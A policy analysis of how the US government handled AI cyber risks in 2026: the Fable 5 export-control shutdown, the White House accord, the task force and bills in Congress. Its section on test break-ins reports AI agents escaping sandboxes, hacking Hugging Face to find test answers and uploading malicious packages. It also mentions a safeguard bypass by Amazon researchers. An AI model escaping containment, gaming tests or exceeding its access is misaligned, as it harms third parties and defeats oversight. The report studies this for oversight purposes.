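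Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 to coordinate federal cybersecurity work. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, notes that it has only 85 employees and few powers, so its influence depends on how close the director is to the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly pushed for an executive order on AI partly because he thought the director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand without warning either man. He signed a revised order on 2 June (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

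Eight weeks is fairly quick for a new presidential policy, but the practical work took longer. On 13 May, five weeks after the announcement, the House members wrote to Cairncross to ask for a plan to handle the large number of newly discovered flaws, a process for noticing sudden jumps in what models can do, and access for CISA. They evidently thought the government still lacked all three. Gold Eagle did not open until July.

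Anthropic's leaders made the most important protective decision themselves when they limited the model's release because of what their testers had found. They had already decided this when Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on 10 April that the company had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out." The April response therefore doesn't show what officials would have done if a less cautious developer had built such a model first.

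### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organizations (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the background, drawing partly on reporting by the *Washington Post*. Officials had approved a list of 111 organizations that would get the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then told the officials it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

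The table combines their account with Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's own posts, including its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Times are Eastern.

| Date | Who knew or acted |
| --- | --- |
| Before 9 June | Anthropic tells the government several times about the planned release, and the government doesn't object, according to a source close to the company |
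| By 11 June | Amazon's researchers find a way around some of Fable's safeguards and tell Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentions the finding to White House officials on a call about something else; they send him to Bessent, and the two speak that day |
| 11–12 June | At least five other companies call senior officials |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source |
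| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposes export controls |
| 12 June, by 10 p.m. | Both models are offline worldwide |
| 14–16 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington without reaching a deal |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 is open to the public again |

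Lutnick's letter required a license before any foreign person could use the models, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter did not order a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw its latest model. The Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call with a deadline but no details of the threat. Anthropic deserves less sympathy if it knew about the danger and refused to fix it than if it never had the chance.

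### Whether the shutdown was justified

There is a good case that the government was right to act quickly. Anthropic itself had judged Mythos-level hacking skills too dangerous for the public, so the safety of Fable depended on its safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people could easily get around those safeguards, the government would have grounds to step in, as it might with other dangerous technologies. The warning also came from a credible source, Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little reason to exaggerate a problem with the company's product.

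An official who heard the report on a Thursday could not know how many criminals had already found the same method. If the report was right, studying it for a week would have given attackers another week with the model. The government could instead shut off access and restore it if the report turned out to be wrong, and it did eventually restore access. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as an isolated case.

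The case against the shutdown is that other models could do what Fable did for Amazon's researchers, who used it to find a number of software flaws and produce one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later gave the same work to other models. Less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tried could produce the demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic's results are right, taking Fable offline kept almost nothing from attackers.

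Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But it showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, and she also told Axios that the findings did not justify such a drastic reaction. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testing center examined the safeguards before and after the company improved them and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Government testers could have run the same comparison before Lutnick sent the letter, but there is no public evidence that they did. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he pointed to the testing center when asked who had done the analysis. The center appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but a test of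 hacking ability would not show whether Amazon had found a serious flaw in Fable's safeguards.

Amazon's finding also concerned Fable, and the order covered Mythos 5 as well. Trusted organizations were using Mythos 5 to repair their own software, so the shutdown took a tool away from defenders for at least two weeks.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that even a sound technical case needed a trusted process, because without one the government had to take one technology company's word over another's. He is right that the process was the weak point. The government decided in about a day and then spent 18 days working out what would satisfy it. According to press accounts, officials at first wanted safeguards that nobody could get around, which many experts say no developer can build. They settled for much less, a filter Anthropic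 added that stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before.

Officials had no agreed scale for judging how serious such a finding was. In late June, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a technique by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it needs and how easily others could find it. Judging by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score close to zero on the first criterion. Someone who believed Anthropic had lost control of its safeguards would have scored it much higher.

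Some people suspected retaliation. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models. In late August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that label unlawful and wrote that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). Her ruling did not cover the Commerce Department's letter. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, which suggests that officials were worried about hacking skills, not only Anthropic.

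### The legal dispute over the Commerce letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but no earlier letter had been this broad.

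The letter cited a rule on military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that Lutnick feared such users could deploy the models. But the restriction applied to all foreigners, including those from US allies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not specify which military intelligence uses the models would enable.

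The harder legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" principle, the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Somebody who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the file of numbers that makes up the model. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology was not a release.

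The government's best reply is probably that distillation lets a rival extract some of the technology through ordinary access. The essay finds this unpersuasive because the rules don't count sharing the runnable version of ordinary software with a foreigner as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes work out the original code from it.

On 18 June, four House members from both parties also questioned the procedure, asking Lutnick whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice steps that the export control statute requires for emerging technologies. They also asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later said that no other department had reviewed the decision and that the kind of letter the department had sent did not need such a review.

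No court has settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a company that relied on the models, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, saying the order had done "existential" harm to its business (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (law firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). The government could therefore use the same method again, though a developer with enough at stake could still persuade a judge to stop it.

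### Break-ins by AI agents during tests

In July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on several models in a sealed environment when an agent got onto the internet, exploited previously unknown software flaws and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Bailey (2026) explains in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that the agent was looking for the test's answers.

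Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, OpenAI staff found clues in their logs that their agent had escaped. Reuters reported that this was at least a week after the first signs of trouble. Hugging Face had already reported the hack to the FBI by the time OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI publicly admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible.

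The victim had therefore reported to the FBI before it heard from OpenAI. The delay in July did little harm because the target was one technology company. If the agent had broken into a power company, officials might have had to decide how to respond without knowing whether a foreign government was attacking the country. Players in RAND's crisis games faced similar uncertainty about who was behind an attack.

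OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations during tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic, 2026). Two of the three organizations had not noticed the break-ins, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026).

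Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by 9 September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models had been told they were working in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide what they did. British government testers reported a separate incident involving Claude.

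Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, in which their models had entered real companies' systems. CNN reported Meta's in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

None of these accounts credits a US agency with finding a break-in. It is also unclear when federal officials learned of the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google. The known federal response was mild and came mostly afterward. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing in August, and Trump called on the companies to police themselves in September. In October, the NSA, CISA and the Commerce Department's center published their guide to handling incidents during training and testing.

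OpenAI and two independent research firms gave the detailed public explanation of the Hugging Face hack in reports published on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Private experts can do this work well, but the government then depends on the company responsible to open its records. OpenAI left some matters undisclosed, according to the same article.

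Federal reporting duties, which fall mainly on victims, would not have caught most of these incidents early. Two of Anthropic's first three victims did not know they had anything to report. Requiring developers to report incidents would help more, but only if they also had to look for them. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing old test records after a rival's failure became public.

### What was missing in each episode

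The table applies the five functions to the three episodes.

| Function | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Agent break-ins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Anthropic told officials before the release | Amazon told officials two days after the release | Hugging Face found one; Anthropic found its own cases later; no US agency is known to have found any |
| Evaluate | The NSA and reportedly the Commerce Department's center had the model in April; CISA waited until June | The center had reportedly tested the model; no public sign that anyone checked Amazon's finding before the order | Companies and private firms investigated |
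| Warn | The largest banks heard on the first day, with nothing in writing | Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline, and the public got no explanation | A federal guide appeared in October |
| Decide | Eight weeks to an executive order | About a day | No binding decision about such tests is publicly known |
| Respond | Companies began fixing flaws; Gold Eagle opened in July | Both models went offline within hours and stayed off for up to 18 days | Hugging Face responded to the intrusion itself; the FBI had its report |

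The government's response to the agent break-ins suffered most from a lack of information. The tests took place on company networks, and the evidence was in company logs. A larger staff at CISA or the NSA would not have found the evidence sooner without access to those logs or a prompt report from someone who had access.

The government had a different problem with authority in each of the three episodes. In April, nobody below the president could settle who was in charge, so the Treasury, the budget office and the cyber director acted separately while CISA waited for the model. In June, officials had to use a law written for exports of goods and technology, which let them act quickly but gave them a weak legal basis. In July, the FBI could investigate the hack of Hugging Face as a crime, but nobody at OpenAI had meant to commit one.

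Missing expertise explains only part of the government's difficulties. The government had people who could test Mythos in April, and in June the Commerce Department's center could judge Fable's safeguards well enough to help end the dispute. The problem was that the officials who made the decision on 12 June did not have to ask for that judgment or wait for it. Expertise was scarcer among the agencies that had to use the new models. When CISA finally got Mythos Preview, it still needed guidance on what it was allowed to do with the model.

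## What the White House wants

The June shutdown showed that the White House will compel an AI company to comply when officials are worried enough. It is less clear whether the administration wants permanent offices in place before the next emergency. The table places its main acts of 2026 on the ladder of political appetite, which runs from a statement up to a law and an appropriation.

| Date | Act | What it added | Place on the ladder |
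| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Legislative framework | A request that Congress ensure security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models | Statement |
| 21 May | Draft of EO 14409, withdrawn before signing | Nothing, since Trump didn't sign it | None |
| 2 June | EO 14409 | New duties for existing agencies | Order without new money |
| 29 September | Accord with six AI companies | Public promises by the companies | Statement, with signatures |
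| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | A coordinating group with 120 days to report | Temporary body without a known budget |

### The March framework

In March, the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national AI law. Their best-known aim was to stop states from regulating AI in their own ways, but the White House also asked Congress to make sure that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models and the dangers they pose.

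This was an early sign that the administration saw a gap in the government's knowledge. But the framework also advised Congress to rely on existing regulators rather than create a new federal body to write rules for AI. The two requests are compatible, because an agency can hire better testers without gaining power over companies, and a testing center established in law would not be a regulator. The framework therefore allowed for a modest dedicated office, though it didn't ask for one.

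A recommendation commits the administration to little, so its budget request is a better guide to its priorities. For 2027, the administration proposed a large cut to CISA, and the Treasury did not specifically request money for Gold Eagle.

### From 90 days of access to 30

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April made technical capacity an urgent issue. In response, officials drafted an executive order under which the government would ask developers for 90 days of early access to their most capable models. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony. EY, the accounting and consulting firm, reports that the administration shelved the draft after White House officials and companies raised concerns about its effect on innovation. Under the order Trump signed on 2 June, the government asks for up to 30 days of early access.

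The objection to 90 days was reasonable. Estimates of China's lag behind American models range from three to eight months. Holding a new model back for three months could use up more than a third of an eight-month lead, and all of a three-month one. It would also delay access for the trusted partners, who need the model to repair their software.

However, the calculation overstates how much a longer review would have delayed research, because a developer can keep training its next model while the government examines the current one. The longer period would also have let testers find a problem, wait for the developer to fix it, and test the model again. Thirty days may be enough if the government has plenty of testers, but the order didn't provide money to hire any.

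*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House fact sheet for the final order, reflects both of the administration's motives, security and innovation. It warns that "new cyber and national security considerations emerge" as AI improves, but also says that the government should partner with innovators and "not stifle them". The order likewise creates a classified review of new models but rules out mandatory licensing.

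### The September accord

By late September, the break-ins by AI agents had made the dangers much harder to dismiss. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), some technology executives had suggested slowing the development of frontier AI to avoid risking a loss of control. Trump instead signed an accord at the White House on 29 September with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

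Each company promised four layers of control over its frontier models. It will monitor what its models can do, including in hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure they don't break into computers. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and so will an independent auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

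Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the companies were already doing several of these things. Their efforts don't always succeed. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

The larger weakness for the government's preparedness is that none of the four layers includes the government. If the accord had been in force in July, OpenAI's internal team might have noticed the escape sooner, and its auditor might have found the fault that allowed it. Both would have reported to OpenAI's board, but the four layers would not have required anyone to tell CISA or the FBI.

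Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. But it does give journalists, customers and members of Congress a written standard to hold the companies to, and its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

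The people at the signing disagreed about what the accord meant. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's agents broke into other organizations' computers. If the report is right, it is a strong argument against relying on companies to police themselves, because OpenAI's staff noticed the danger but could not get their leaders to act.

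Trump did ask Congress for a law that day. He wanted it to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force

Trump told reporters at the time of the accord that he was considering a ten-person committee on AI safety and would soon name an "AI czar". On 4 October, he announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge.

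| Member | Main job | Role in the task force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chair; helps run the working group on the accord |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defense and the Pentagon's chief technology officer | Vice chair; builds the system for companies to report incidents |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | One of the four leaders |
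| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | One of the four leaders |
| JD Vance | Vice president | Member |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Member |

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vance and Bessent are members of the group. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That gives it direct access to the people who make the decisions. Wiles and Bessent both had a large say in the dispute over Anthropic's models earlier in the year.

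### What the charter asks for

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. The charter directs it to look at threats from AI, how they are reported and the government's capacity to respond.

Members have 120 days to do the work. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that this period began when the charter was adopted, which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would put it at 1 February.

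The group also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an outside panel. The report will assess the risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, in biosecurity and technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, and in "model control and accountability". This scope improves on the published June documents, which neglected biological weapons and AI agents that behave in unintended ways.

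The administration does not appear to have announced a budget, permanent staff or legal powers for the task force. Attendees at the October meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The task force's leaders have powers in their main jobs. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has done so against companies that broke their own privacy promises. It could try the same approach with a company that signed the accord and ignored it, though there is no public sign that Ferguson plans to. Michael can influence what the Pentagon buys, which matters to any company that wants military contracts. Clayton can ask the intelligence agencies what foreign governments are doing with AI. These powers make the task force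 stronger than its lack of a budget suggests, but they belong to the officials' agencies and will stay there when the task force finishes its work.

### The plan for reporting incidents

The task force's most useful project is probably Michael's reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The summer's incidents showed why the government needs it. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) notes that companies often disclosed break-ins by their agents weeks or months afterward, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

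A regular channel would also have helped in the Fable dispute, when officials learned of Amazon's finding from a chance remark on a call. Amazon could have sent the technical details to people able to check them, and Lutnick might have had a proper assessment before he wrote his letter.

In the week of the October meeting, the four leaders warned AI companies not to report incidents late or leave problems unfixed, and said that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". According to Stan, the group's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The warning is tougher than anything in the accord, but the leaders didn't identify a federal law that requires companies to report such incidents promptly. A company that reports late would mainly risk losing the administration's goodwill. The leading developers learned in June that losing it can be expensive,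 but a smaller company with no government business might not care.

Running the system from the Pentagon could also discourage some companies from reporting. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Anthropic's models, a company in a similar dispute might hesitate to send the department a list of its own failures. Companies would have more reason to report if a law specified what officials could do with the information.

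The task force met again on 12 November. Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. Constantin, citing Reuters, writes that members also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

The task force can recommend protecting companies from customer lawsuits over what they report, but only Congress can provide that protection, so reporting will eventually need a statute to work well. The 2015 information-sharing law was due to expire on 11 December.

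### Missing expertise and the absence of CISA

Criticism began within a day of the announcement, when Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible role in the project. CISA was still absent from public discussion of the group on 2 November. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts warned the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

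The complaint about expertise has some merit. Clayton is a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, and his confirmation hearing for the intelligence job was only in July. Ferguson is also a lawyer, Kupor was a venture capitalist and Michael was an executive at Uber. None of them made a career of testing AI models or defending networks. Senior officials don't need to do that work themselves, and the science council and the agencies can advise them. But the June shutdown showed the risk of not requiring decision-makers to consult people who understand the model.

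The absence of CISA is harder to defend. Even after its staff cuts, CISA has the advisers who know hospitals and water utilities. If Michael's system gets a report about an agent that can break into hospital equipment, it will be CISA's job to turn the report into advice that a hospital can use. The administration could answer that the president told the task force to contact infrastructure providers directly, and that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross helps Clayton run the working group on the accord, but Cairncross' office coordinates policy.

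On 17 November, the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) posted a letter urging Clayton to bring together CISA, NIST, the national laboratories, AI developers and infrastructure operators. It says that some large banks have found unauthorized AI agents in customers' accounts and can't always tell whether the customer sent them. If a bank blocks all such agents, it will lock out some legitimate ones, but admitting them may let in a thief. The letter asks NIST to write standards for defensive AI tools and CISA to help hospitals, banks and utilities adopt them.

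Clayton could fix this quickly by adding CISA's acting director to the group, which wouldn't require a law or new money. If CISA still has no clear role when the task force reports in February, it will be reasonable to conclude that the administration doesn't see warning ordinary operators as a central part of AI security.

### Fear of China, of regulation and of AI itself

The administration has at least three worries about AI, and they lead to different policies. One is that China will catch up. Trump said the task force would ensure that "America continues to lead the World" in the technology. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, called AI systems "the most powerful tools we have ever had" for strengthening computer defenses and keeping ahead of adversaries, according to the military news site SOFX. On this view, delaying an American model can weaken American security.

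The White House also worries that regulation will slow companies down. On the day of the accord, Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he says will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. He has come close to dismissing fears about AI altogether, pushing back on calls for new safety rules and praising the companies for "tremendous self-policing" after a summer in which their own tests had led to real break-ins.

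Yet the same administration took two of Anthropic's models off the market, delayed one of OpenAI's and asked companies to pause secret work on breaking encryption. These actions suggest that officials think the danger is real. They also suggest that alarm can outweigh the fear of regulation when officials face a particular model or discovery, though usually not when they write general policy.

China is a reason to release models quickly, but also to guard them against theft and keep dangerous discoveries secret. That helps explain why the administration gave the NSA so much work while it avoided creating a regulator. The NSA can protect companies from Chinese spies and examine their models without the president having to say he favors regulation.

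### Coordination without lasting offices

These acts show that the White House wants coordination, but there is little sign so far that it wants permanent offices. The administration has assigned new duties to existing agencies, obtained promises from companies and formed a group of officials who already have demanding jobs. To compel a company, it used an existing export control law. None of the five acts in the table created a body with a permanent head, its own staff and a budget.

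There are sensible reasons for working this way. Setting up an agency takes years, whereas the NSA already has equipment and staff with clearances. A new office designed around the threats of March 2026 might also have missed the agent break-ins of July. Trump's interest in the subject has grown, from a recommendation to Congress in the spring to a task force in the autumn that includes the vice president.

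The task force depends on the attention of a few senior people, and very little of this would last if they lost interest. It is unclear whether the task force will continue after it reports. A different president could end it with a short announcement or by no longer calling meetings.

The task force's report in February 2027 will be the best evidence yet of what the White House wants. A recommendation to give the testing center a statutory basis, or to require developers to report incidents, would go much further than the administration has gone so far. The president's budget request for 2028 would be stronger evidence, but it is legally due on 1 February, eleven days before the task force's deadline. Presidents often send their budgets late and can amend them, so the White House could still request money for an AI security office after the report.

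## What Congress, the public and the companies want

Only Congress can give an AI security office a legal basis and a dependable budget. In 2026, members of both parties sponsored bills that would do one or both, and a House committee approved one of them with no votes against. The table shows the main proposals and how far each had advanced.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Highest step on record |
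| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Obernolte, Babin, Mann and Franklin (R); Foushee (D) | Put the Commerce Department's testing center into law, with $20 million a year | Committee vote, 25 June |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Young and Blackburn (R); Cantwell and Hickenlooper (D) | Put the center into law | Bill, 26 February |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin (R); Trahan, Peters and Subramanyam (D) | Put the center into law, with $100 million a year; set rules for developers; override some state laws | Discussion draft, 4 June |
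| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The same six | Require outside assessments of the largest developers; give the commerce secretary emergency powers | Bill, 23 July |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R); Blumenthal (D) | Create a testing program in the Energy Department | Bill |

Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any that haven't become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire and have to start again.

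### A unanimous vote for the testing center

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on 18 June. A week later, the House Science Committee approved it 29–0. Members also added to the center's work, which would include developing standards for AI agents, studying how to explain what models do, and tracking how well AI can carry out AI research by itself. Hugging Face announced its break-in three weeks after the vote, so these members were thinking about agents before the summer's incidents became public.

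The bill would name the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, bringing back the initials CAISI.

The committee put off deciding how to fund the center. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know what the center would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on technical experts. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, withdrew an amendment on appropriations and loan repayments, which matter to the center because it is spending a $10 million loan.

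The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding "should perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments", but he didn't want the figure to endanger the bill later, presumably because he expected a larger one to lose votes. The unanimous vote is therefore good evidence that both parties want the center to exist, but weaker evidence that they would fund one large enough to do its job.

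On the same day, the committee voted 29–0 for a bill that would have NIST, in consultation with CISA, run a voluntary program and a national database for flaws and failures in AI systems. This would provide a way to learn about these problems without creating an office, and could cover some of what Gold Eagle leaves out.

### The money for 2027

Obernolte's bill would only authorize spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows that the administration asked to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. The bill would authorize $8 million less for that year than the administration requested.

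The administration has been reluctant to fund AI security, as its proposed cuts to CISA show. This request is a partial exception. But NIST describes the request's purpose as speeding up innovation, spreading American AI around the world and dominating foreign competitors, so some of the increase may go to work that has little to do with security threats.

The center would also be growing while NIST, its parent agency, shrinks. NIST's laboratory programs received $843.9 million in 2026. The administration requested $729.2 million for 2027, and the House version provides $725.4 million, a cut of about 14 percent from 2026. NIST plans to protect its work on AI, cybersecurity and biotechnology, which should soften the effect on the center, but the center would still have fewer NIST colleagues to borrow when a test requires unusual expertise.

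NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, competes for money with some popular agencies, such as the FBI. A single annual bill funds both the Commerce and Justice Departments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* provides $77.341 billion in total, $670 million less than in 2026. The Commerce Department would get $10.2 billion, which is $981 million less than in 2026 but $1.5 billion more than the administration requested, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The summary attacks the cuts to NIST.

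The wording of the final bill also matters, because it could cap the center's funding without setting a minimum. For 2026, Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research, including "up to" $10 million for the center, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October with stopgap funding, which normally keeps agencies at the previous year's rate, so the center can't count on an increase until Congress passes a full-year bill.

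### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte's more ambitious proposal began as a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which he released on 4 June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. That totals $300 million over three years, compared with $120 million over six years in the bill the Science Committee approved.

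According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos and its hacking abilities motivated her to support the bill. Without that announcement, there might have been no bipartisan draft in June.

The draft quickly met resistance. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements for companies. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and organized labor. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) said many observers thought it was unlikely to get out of committee.

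On 23 July, the same six members introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a narrower bill drawn from the draft. It would require the largest developers to undergo continuing assessments by licensed outside organizations, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

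Such a power would be a much better legal basis for a shutdown than the export controls that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used against Anthropic in June. But it might not have covered that case, because a judge might not have accepted Amazon's finding as evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the FRONTIER Act with reservations in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems and pushed for a committee session on the bill in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER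 Act* (2026).

A member of Congress can support the FRONTIER Act without wanting a new federal office, because outside organizations would do the routine checking. But a commerce secretary with emergency powers would need trusted testers to determine when a danger was real, so passing the bill would strengthen the argument for a well-funded center.

### The quarrel over state laws

The June draft would have preempted, or overridden, state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan faced significant pushback over the proposal. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws that put new duties on developers for risk disclosure, audits or incident reporting. States could still protect consumers and children.

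Those three areas appear to include the reporting duties in California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act. Developers would rather follow one set of rules than several. Supporters of the state laws fear that weaker federal rules would replace binding state ones. A single national rule on incident reports makes sense only if it is at least as strong as the rules it replaces.

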